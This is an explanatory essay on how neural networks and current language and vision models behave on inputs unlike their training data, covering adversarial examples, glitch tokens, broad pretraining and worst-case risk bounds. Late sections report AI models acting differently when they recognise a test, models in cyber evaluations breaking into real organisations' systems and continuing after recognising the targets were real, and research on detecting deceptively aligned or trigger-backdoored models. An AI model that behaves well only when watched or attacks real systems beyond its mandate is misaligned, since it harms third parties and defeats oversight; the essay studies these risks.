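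The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the region where the ray ends up. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem also excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Convolutions, the usual kinds of pooling and shortcut connections between layers all keep a network piecewise linear, so the result covers most image classifiers of its time. It does not cover transformers, the design behind most current language models, because their attention step is not piecewise linear.

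A common way to make a network less confident is to divide all its logits by a fixed number, the temperature. This does not prevent the effect, since it only replaces *a* with a fraction of *a*.

The effect does depend on the architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of terms centred on the training examples $x_l$:

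$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Each term fades as *x* moves away from its example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. A classifier therefore need not be highly confident far from the data.

### Failures inside the allowed range

Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. If 0 is black and 1 is white, for example, an image cannot be ten times brighter than white.

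They therefore also tested valid images. They multiplied each image of random noise by the smallest number that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%, then set every value above 1 to 1. The typical multiplier for CIFAR-10 was 8.1, so roughly 88% of the values in such an image end up at the maximum, making it mostly white with scattered specks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. For the MNIST network the share was 98.7%.

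Networks can give high confidence to meaningless images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary search to find such images. A program altered images at random, ran each one through the network, and kept the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits had an error rate of 0.94% on real digits. Its median confidence on images evolved for 200 rounds was 99.99%, although they looked like static.

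The search worked less well on ImageNet. When it altered pixels one by one, the median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, though for 45 of the 1,000 classes it found static that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. A version of the search that produced regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, and the share given to one class may be far larger than the region its real members occupy. An image can lie deep within that share and still be far from any training picture. Many of the patterned images did contain something typical of their class. The "starfish" image, for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Training had only required the network to tell starfish from 999 other classes, and the colours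 may have been enough for that.

### Small changes that matter too much

Even an input very close to a training image can be one that P would almost never produce. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, while keeping pixel values within the allowed range. They called the altered images adversarial examples. One of their small MNIST networks classified every training image correctly, but changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made it misclassify all of them. Random noise about five times as large (0.3) caused errors on only 5%.

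A linear classifier shows why the direction of a change matters so much. Suppose its logit is *w*·*x* and the image *x* has *d* pixels. Random noise of typical size δ per pixel usually shifts the logit by about δ‖*w*‖, because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. A change of the same overall size along *w* shifts it by $\sqrt{d}\,\delta\lVert w \rVert$, which is 28 times as much for MNIST's 784-pixel images. The same geometry explains why models stayed close to the accuracy line in the previous section. Many neural networks are approximately linear over short distances.

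These inputs can also fool networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, and gave the images to the other network. It got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for one ImageNet network and found that a network with a different architecture gave about a fifth of them the same label, far more than would be expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

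An attacker can also start from a picture unrelated to the task. In an example from Sehwag and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks had an average confidence of 0.53 on unrelated pictures and 1.00 on slightly altered copies of them.

### Large changes that matter too little

A network can also fail by not reacting to a change that matters. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier in which every step can be reversed. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image does, but it uses only a thousand of them, the logits, to classify the image.

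Jacobsen and colleagues used an image classifier that can run backwards, reconstructing an image from its logits and the network's remaining output numbers. If we combine the logits from a picture of a dog with the remaining numbers from a picture of a teapot and run the network backwards, we get an image that looks like the teapot but has exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the dog. This worked for almost any pair of pictures. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as that of ordinary networks of the time. They also searched for such images on a standard network, which cannot run backwards, and found some that looked like one picture but had nearly the same logits as another.

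Their explanation is that the usual training loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, with its position indicating the digit. A standard network then made no errors on the training images. When they left the pixel out, it got 73.8% wrong, even though the digits were unchanged. This is a very pure example of the shortcut learning described in the previous section.

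*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that training a network to resist small changes can worsen its neglect of meaningful ones. Such training pushes the network to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a training image. Some of those images show a different digit to a human, but the network still gives the original answer.

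### Training on the failures

Adding bad inputs to the training data sometimes works well. Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images in a separate class, retrained the networks, and searched for new fooling images. For ImageNet, the median confidence the search could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for MNIST it still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

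The network that Hein and colleagues trained on noise had a similar weakness. Its confidence was 10% on noise, but when they searched slightly altered versions of each noise image, they found ones on which its confidence averaged 98.5%. Including this search in the training lowered that figure to 11.2%. It made no difference on pictures from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects. Average confidence on those was 76.4% with or without the search.

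### Models of 2025 and 2026

All of these networks are small and old. A current language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Every sequence of tokens is a valid input, but some tokens may hardly ever have appeared in the training data.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, failed at least one of these tasks for 29,451 of its 248,320 tokens (11.9%), and Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, did so for 17.2%. This is a loose test, since a model can miscount the letters of a familiar word. But some of the failures also affect ordinary answers. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the name was written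 as "fortawesome", which is a single token.

One possible cause is that such tokens are rare in training. The token "rastructure", for example, fails for Qwen3.8-27B. It is in the vocabulary because the program that cuts text into tokens builds "Infrastructure" out of it, and in ordinary text it nearly always disappears into the longer token. The failure counts alone do not prove that rarity is the cause. But Tang and colleagues could repair 85% of the failing tokens, on average, by replacing them with other tokens that spell the same characters. The problem in those cases was therefore the particular token and not the text. (They cite reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but did not test those models.)

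For images, *Seeing without Looking* can be compared fairly directly with the older work on noise. It tested seven open vision-language models on questions about pictures and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The table shows how often five of them answered "unknown".

| Model | 75% noise mixed in | 75% of the picture blacked out | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 9% | 0% |
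| Molmo-7B | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models could still answer many of the questions about noisy pictures correctly, so "Unknown" isn't always the best answer to those. It is clearly the best answer when there is no picture, but even the two models that did well on noise never chose it then, so their tendency to answer "Unknown" seems specific to noise.

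The study also has a modern parallel to the dog and the teapot. It used an image editor to replace an object in each picture with an unrelated one, then asked the models whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but the models answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, down from well over 90% on the unedited pictures. Apparently, the rest of the scene was often enough for them to keep answering yes.

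Larger commercial models also fail when an image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave only the text to models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. With extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from nonexistent medical images, its answers included heart attacks and melanoma, so a patient whose upload fails could receive such a diagnosis.

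A missing image is a different kind of input from static, and much more common. When an image was missing, the leading models of 2025 still often gave confident answers without any basis. Asadi and colleagues also note that some newer versions of a model did this more often than older ones.

Networks have improved unevenly on inputs unlike their training data. On noise, two of the open models are much more cautious than the classifiers of 2018, but the optimised adversarial patches that Liang and colleagues tested in 2026 still made current models miss a person. Good behaviour on one kind of unusual input is a poor guide to behaviour on another. It is impossible to say how much has changed overall, because none of these studies repeats an old experiment on a new model under the same conditions.

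### Existence and frequency

Most of the failures in this section came from a deliberate search or a deliberate edit. A search that succeeds proves that at least one such input exists. It does not tell us how many there are. If an MNIST classifier had 10^1000 fooling images, they would still be only about one in 10^888 of its input space, and nobody would ever come across one by drawing images at random. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples are extremely improbable and yet lie close to virtually every test image, but they admitted that they did not know how often they occur. (For one pair of digits, Liu and colleagues found that unrecognisable images far outnumber real ones even at the logits typical of real digits.)

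We also could not tell from a count how likely the failures are in use. Most of X may consist of inputs that never arrive, while a single input may arrive every day if a spammer has found that it works or an app sends the same blank message whenever an upload fails.

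## Does training on very broad data remove the problem?

Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training data. A night-time photograph is unfamiliar to a network trained only on daytime pictures, but not to one trained on both. A developer who cannot predict Q may therefore try to make P so broad that almost any Q falls inside it. Current language and vision models are trained on very broad data, much of it from the public internet, which includes night-time photographs, X-rays, tax forms, spam and hundreds of languages. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) assumes that training at this scale has probably exposed models to most existing domains, or kinds of image.

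If that premise is right, many of the drops in performance that Recht, Koh and their colleagues measured came from narrow training data, and broader data should reduce them.

### What CLIP gained

The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million pictures from the web with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, a user supplies the names of the classes, and CLIP picks the name that matches best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the task.

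Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures that Recht and colleagues collected. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose about 6 points on the same pictures.

A fair comparison has to allow for the accuracy line. If β gives the accuracy under Q that the line for ordinary models predicts, a model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

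$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_P(f)).$$

Suppose the line predicts 87% accuracy under Q for a model with 95% accuracy under P. If the model actually gets 92% under Q, its effective robustness is five points. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports large gains on this measure across seven natural shifts. CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

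Fang and colleagues then asked which of CLIP's unusual features was responsible for its effective robustness. To test the role of language, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained one network with the captions and another with the usual class labels. The captions gave no real gain in effective robustness. Earlier work had already ruled out the amount of data, because more data moves a model along the accuracy line rather than off it. They concluded that the diversity of CLIP's pictures explained nearly all of its gain.

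Adapting a model to a narrower dataset can undo some of this gain. When OpenAI trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, even without this extra training, CLIP did better than standard models under natural shifts but generally not under the other kinds of shift tested.

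### Did the web already contain the test?

Broad data might help because a network learns features that carry over to new kinds of images. It might also help because the supposedly new kinds are already in the training data. For example, one standard test of distribution shift uses sketches of ImageNet objects, and the web is full of sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated these explanations. They built a classifier to tell photographs from renditions (such as drawings and paintings), applied it to about 200 million web images, and trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 57 million.

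| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. This proportion hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. More photographs did help a little, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

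This finding undermines the idea that CLIP had learned to generalise across styles, but not the practical case for broad data. Someone who needs a network to classify drawings has no reason to mind that it learned from drawings. The practical problem is that the web still leaves out some inputs, including some surprisingly ordinary ones. CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. OpenAI searched the training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. The CLIP paper calls it a "naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset will make all data effectively in-distribution.

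Later models do handle some things that the web hardly contains. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture out of small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model scored 99.8% on clean pictures, 88.2% on the distortion it handled best and 24.6% on the one it handled worst. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess. The comparison with 19 human volunteers is more informative. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the other three. This is progress on unfamiliar input, but the large model had still missed a good deal of usable information in the stickered pictures, since training on the distortions raised its score on them to 67.4%.

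### Broad pretraining in other fields

Developers now use broad pretraining well beyond photographs. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) isolates the effect of breadth by varying the number of data sources from 1 to 20 while holding model size and the total amount of training fixed. With more sources, the model did better on systems outside the training data, including some from disciplines it had never trained on, and did only slightly worse on the sources it was trained on.

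The gains elsewhere are mostly in general accuracy. *nnFoundation* (2026) fine-tuned radiology models on one dataset and tested them on another with different hospitals, scanners and patients. Broad pretraining raised the score on the second dataset from 70.4 to 74.9 on the Dice scale, which measures how well two outlines overlap, with 100 as a perfect match. But the share of performance that the models kept under this shift rose by only 1.4%, from 87.4%. The pretrained model scored higher on both datasets, but its score still fell by almost as large a proportion between them.

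*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that make predictions from tables. Models pretrained on real tables tended to perform best under distribution shift, but their performance dropped at least as much as that of models pretrained on synthetic tables. The study covers only three datasets.

A chatbot's developers usually follow broad pretraining with fine-tuning, a narrower stage in which the model learns from examples of prompts and good replies. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this stage with prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period, region or group of users, and tested them on prompts from another. For each test, they also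 fine-tuned a second model from the same base model on prompts like those in the test. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the second model's reply better in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the training and test prompts came from different groups of users.

Both models had the same broad pretraining, but it did not make up for the mismatch in the later stage. However, the 73% is a rate of lost comparisons, and even a slightly worse reply counts as a loss, so the losing replies may still have been usable.

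Even very broad training data come from the past. According to *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), the topics and style of web text drift over the years, and a model does steadily worse as the gap between its training data and the test data grows. Performance drops more when a model is trained on older text and tested on newer text than the reverse, and every deployed model is in the first situation.

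### The number of possible texts

Large training corpora contain nearly every word that a user is likely to type. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), each of three web corpora contained at least 99.98% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Sequences of words are a different matter. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, examined GPT-2, an early language model, on inputs of 25 tokens, about the length of one long sentence. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of such inputs is

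$$50{,}257^{25} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{117}.$$

A corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10^14 different stretches of that length, or about one in 10^103.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only sensible text. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10^25 sensible texts of 25 tokens, and the corpus would contain at most one in 100 billion of them. Most long prompts, taken as a whole, are therefore new to a model.

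A model may still handle combinations that were not in its training data. An MNIST classifier gets nearly all of its test digits right, although it was not trained on those exact images. The argument from size shows only that a model cannot rely on having been trained on everything. It has to generalise from the combinations in its training data to others, and it may do so well for some and badly for others. For CLIP, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that adding a domain to the training data did not always help with classes missing from that domain. Training on sketches of cats and chairs, for example, might not help much with a sketch of a dog.

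Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied one such gap. They trained language models on records of chess games, leaving out every game that contained a check, an attack on the king that the player must answer at once. They then gave the models new games up to the first check. The legal reply that a model rated highest was the move the player had actually made in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with normal training. Training on games without checks had apparently taught the models most of what makes one legal reply better than another.

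It had not taught them to make only legal replies. Marosi and Antal trained another model on games that included checks, but gave it no training signal on the replies. That model put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with normal training. Once the signal was restored, only a million tokens of training moved a third of the probability away from such moves, although a new model would have needed more than a hundred times as many tokens to learn to answer check reliably.

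The repair was also narrow. A player cannot block a check from a knight, only move the king or capture the knight. Training one of the models on replies to knight checks raised its probability of replying legally to new knight checks from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Chess has exact rules and these models were small, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary language. But the experiment shows how broad training can make a gap easy to repair without showing where it is.

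### Errors that change the next input

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or opening web pages, and each action affects its next input. Its errors can therefore lead to situations its training data did not contain.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. For a task with *T* steps, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the network chooses a wrong action at step *t* in a situation the expert would have reached. An ordinary test on held-out recordings estimates the average of these probabilities, ε. If every situation came from the expert's distribution, the network would make *T*ε errors on average.

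After its first error, however, the network may be in a situation that no expert ever reached. The test gives no guarantee there, and at worst every later action is wrong too. A first error at step *t* then leads to at most *T* − *t* + 1 wrong actions, and it happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. Summing over the steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong actions}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T^2 \varepsilon .$$

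The bound grows with the square of the length of the task. An invented example with an error rate of 1% at every step shows the difference this can make:

| Length of task | Errors have no after-effects | No recovery after an error | Even chance of recovery at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 wrong actions | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 37.2 | 1.9 |

If the network cannot recover from a mistake, making the task ten times as long produces about seventy times as many wrong actions. The damage is modest if it has a 50% chance of getting back on track at each step. The network is 99% accurate on the expert's recordings in every column, so testing it on those recordings could not distinguish the cases.

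Broad data may help a model recover from its mistakes, because the web has many examples of people noticing and fixing their own, which recordings of a faultless expert lack. Developers can also train an agent on the situations its own actions lead to, as reinforcement learning does. That removes the mismatch Ross and Bagnell described, but only for the environments used in training. An agent trained on simulated websites still has to handle real ones. Zhao therefore describes making such models robust as more like monitoring a changing system than certifying a fixed classifier.

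### When a model can recognise a test

Web data include a lot of writing about AI tests, and many tests have recognisable features, such as fictional company names or oddly tidy files. A broadly trained model may therefore be able to tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

It matters because a model could follow one rule when an input looks like a test and another when it does not. If every test item looks like a test, the score depends only on the first rule. As with the stars and moons, a larger test set of the same kind would not measure how the model behaves under the second rule.

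Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These counts can be too low, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. They also do not establish that the model would have acted differently in real use.

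### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026

A model can also mistake real use for a test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

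In each run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The evaluators assumed the environment was sealed off, and the prompt told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. Neither company knew this at the time. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could search.

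Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, and the model broke into the real company's systems and obtained login details and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into a different company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

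Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models were pursuing their assigned task on the basis of false information. It also warns against reading much into the difference between the models, because it did not compare them under controlled conditions. The runs lacked the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour.

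More training data might not have prevented the mistake. A realistic simulation can return exactly the same text as a real server, but breaking into the simulation is the assigned task, while breaking into the real server is an attack. The case resembles concept shift because the right action depended on a fact about the connection that the prompt misstated. Zhao warns that a model can look robust on benchmarks that resemble its training data and still fail when a hidden assumption changes.

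The remaining run involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Early in the run, the model had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet connection were real. It then decided that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which was the correct date. Anthropic does not explain why the date misled the model, but training data that end before 2026 contain few or no genuine examples of systems showing that date.

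## Does it follow that behaviour must be known over all inputs?

The case that Liu and colleagues make for obtaining a network's complete output distribution has roughly these steps:

1. The deployment distribution Q is unknown and may give weight to any input in X.
2. Accuracy under P constrains the network only on inputs to which P gives weight.
3. Therefore, assurance about the network in use requires knowledge of its whole input-output mapping.

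Both premises are plausible for a chatbot that anyone can use. They imply that a test score is not enough, but they don't imply that we must know the chatbot's behaviour over all inputs.

### What the training data leave open

Zhao proves a version of premise 2. Let A be a set of inputs that P never produces but Q sometimes does. Suppose two worlds differ only in the right answers on A, so that every yes in one is a no in the other. The training data are the same in both worlds, so training cannot tailor the network to either. Each answer the network gives on A is therefore wrong in one of them. If A makes up 20% of the inputs in use, the error rate is at least 10% in at least one of the worlds, however much data from P the developers collect.

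This rules out a guarantee, but a developer who has seen the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues hold for several similar shifts still has some reason to expect it to hold for the next one.

The proof also concerns the right answers on A, which are separate from the network's outputs there. Running the network gives only its outputs. Someone with a list of all 10^1888 outputs of an MNIST classifier would know which images it classifies as zeros, but would still need a person to say which of those images are zeros. Knowing the whole mapping is therefore not enough to determine the error rate under Q, even if Q is known.

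### The worst case when Q can be anything

Suppose that each input keeps its right answer, and let ℓ(x) be the loss on input *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The input space is finite, so the risk under Q is a weighted average of these losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_{x \in X} Q(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} \ell(x).$$

If Q puts all its weight on an input with the largest loss, the two sides are equal. Hence

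$$\max_Q R_Q(f) = \max_{x \in X} \ell(x).$$

If Q may be any distribution on X, the worst expected loss is the loss on the single worst input. Only this part of the argument holds up. Without some limit on Q, an average over inputs cannot replace a statement about each one.

(The right answers have to stay fixed for this to be of any use. Zhao notes that if the family of possible environments is too large, it includes some with arbitrary labels. Every network then has a worst case of 1.)

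The result is less interesting for ordinary accuracy, where each answer is either right or wrong, because a single error on any input makes the worst-case error rate 1. The MNIST network of Nguyen and colleagues got 0.94% of real digits wrong, so we already know its worst case without exploring the rest of the input space. A user who repeatedly sends one of those digits gets a wrong answer every time.

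The result matters for faults that a network could avoid altogether and that tests have not yet found. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. Its users want it never to suggest anything that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The center calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Since any project description might arrive, the assistant must avoid such behaviour on every input.

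Such a condition also addresses the "non-IID" half of the argument, because it does not depend on the inputs being independent. If no input leads to a catastrophic output, then no sequence of inputs does either, even when a user or the network's own earlier outputs determine the next input.

Randomness in a model's outputs makes it harder to ensure that the model never produces a catastrophic one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues criticise current safety evaluations for focusing on which inputs yield harmful outputs and ignoring the model's randomness. A language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any reply can follow any prompt unless the developers cut off the unlikely tokens. The most one can ask is that, for every input, the probability of a catastrophic output is at most some small ε. The rate of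 catastrophic outputs is then at most ε under every Q, and the chance of any such output in *n* inputs is at most *n*ε.

Angell and colleagues point out that people query these models billions of times a day. By this reasoning, at one billion queries a day, ε must be no more than about 3 × 10^−14 to keep the chance of even one catastrophe in a year below 1%.

### When Q stays within limits

Few applications are open to every possible Q. Suppose instead that Q gives no input more than L times its probability under P. Then

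$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ell(x) \;\le\; \sum_x L\,P(x)\,\ell(x) = L\,R_P(f).$$

If the risk under P is 0.01% and L is 100, the risk under Q is at most 1%. It reaches 1% when every input that the network gets wrong is 100 times as frequent under Q as under P.

A test set can show that the risk is at most 0.0001 if the network makes no errors on about 30,000 items drawn from P, since a network with a higher risk would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. If L were 10,000, the same 1% limit would require three million items without an error.

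In the example where rare cases rise from 1% of the inputs to 40%, L is 40. The risk under P was about 0.011, so the inequality allows an error rate of up to 44%, while the true rate is 24%. The bound is loose because it has to hold even if all the errors are among the inputs that became more frequent.

A similar bound holds even if a share δ of the inputs in use breaks the limit. At worst, the network gets all of those wrong, so the risk is at most $L\,R_P(f) + \delta$. A few strange inputs therefore do little damage to average performance, but they matter much more if even one catastrophic output is unacceptable.

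L is hard to know, and it is infinite if Q ever produces an input that P cannot. Zhao remarks that estimating the ratio of Q to P for high-dimensional inputs is itself an out-of-distribution problem. L can also grow with the length of a conversation, because the input to a chatbot is the whole exchange so far. Suppose new users are at most twice as likely as the old ones to send any given message at any given point. After ten messages, some conversations can be 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as before, so a risk of 0.01% under P gives an upper limit of about 10% under Q.

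Sometimes a developer knows that only the mix of certain groups will change, such as the share of patients from each age group. The worst-case result then applies to groups instead of single inputs, so the largest possible risk is the risk in the worst group. In the example with common and rare cases, that risk is 60%, and the developer needs only two error rates to find it, rather than the outputs for a whole input space. Zhao warns that training for the worst group cannot protect a group missing from the training data, and that a group defined too broadly can hide failures inside it.

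### Three kinds of knowledge that cover every input

"Knowing the behaviour over all inputs" can mean at least three things, and an unknown Q does not support them equally.

| Kind of knowledge | Invented example | What follows if Q is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A property that holds for every input | No image gets a logit above 50 | The property holds under every Q |
| A count of inputs by output | 10^1000 images get a logit above 50 | Almost nothing, unless Q is close to uniform |
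| A probability under a reference distribution | A text drawn from a certain language model triggers a forbidden output with probability 10^−12 | A limit that depends on how far Q is from the reference distribution |

The worst-case result requires knowing a property that holds for every input, which can be far less than knowing the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, we could know that no input produces a logit above 50 without knowing whether the network can distinguish zeros from ones.

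Something outside the network can also guarantee such a property. Suppose a network recommends insulin doses, and a simple program reduces any recommendation above 10 units to 10. No input can then lead to a larger dose, and we can be sure of this without examining the network. This is the clearest reason conclusion 3 is too strong. The Alignment Research Center considers a similar filter for its engineering assistant, but assumes that checking every output would be too expensive. It adds that blocking an output in a high-stakes situation can also be catastrophic if there is no safe fallback.

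A count gives much weaker assurance. To see how much, put the uniform distribution in place of P in the ratio inequality. Say that B of the |X| possible inputs lead to a bad output, so that their uniform probability is B/|X|. If Q is fixed on one 28 by 28 image, that image is 10^1888 times as likely under Q as under the uniform distribution, so L is 10^1888. The limit on the probability of a bad output is

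$$L \times \frac{B}{|X|} = 10^{1888} \times \frac{B}{10^{1888}} = B.$$

A probability is never above 1 anyway, so the limit is useless unless B is zero. If Q is spread evenly over M images, the limit is B/M. With 10^1000 bad images, the limit is 10^900 even if Q is spread evenly over 10^100 images.

An exact count of zero bad inputs would prove that no input leads to a bad output. An estimate from samples is too imprecise to distinguish zero bad images from one, or usually even from 10^1000.

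Nor does a count determine how accurate the network is. According to the abstract of Liu and colleagues, the output distribution "captures the complete input-output mapping relationship". Strictly speaking, it does not. Take a network that classifies every real zero and one correctly, match real zeros with real ones in pairs, and swap the two outputs within each pair. The histogram of outputs is exactly the same as before, but the new network gets every paired digit wrong. (The sampler that Liu and colleagues propose also collects example inputs for each output value, which recovers part of the missing information.)

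An analyst can often do better with a reference distribution that resembles plausible inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests one that is "wide enough" to give some probability to any input that could arrive in use. This makes L finite, but seldom small. If, as before, ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a 25-token text, a reference distribution spread evenly over the sensible texts gives an L of 10^25 for a Q fixed on one of them. A uniform distribution over all 25-token sequences of GPT-2's tokens gives an L of 3.4 × 10^117.

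Wu and Hilton mainly want to use the probability as an alarm for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training. L matters less for this purpose. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident. A model that takes them at a clearly non-zero rate is therefore probably doing so deliberately, and even a rough estimate of the rate could reveal this. Wu and Hilton add that the argument requires defining catastrophe so strictly that a harmless model could not cause one by accident.

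The alarm fails if the reference distribution gives too little weight to the inputs that trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An analyst who thinks of future dates can include them in the distribution. But the Alignment Research Center concedes that the trigger might be a particular input that analysts don't know about and can't construct, in which case this approach would not reveal what the model will do.

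### Inputs that never arrive

A common-sense objection is that a network's behaviour on nearly all of the input space doesn't matter, because the network will never receive those inputs. A service that receives a billion inputs a day for a century handles fewer than 4 × 10^13, which is a tiny fraction of the input space even if every input is different.

As an objection to counts, this is very strong, since images that nobody will ever send decide the total.

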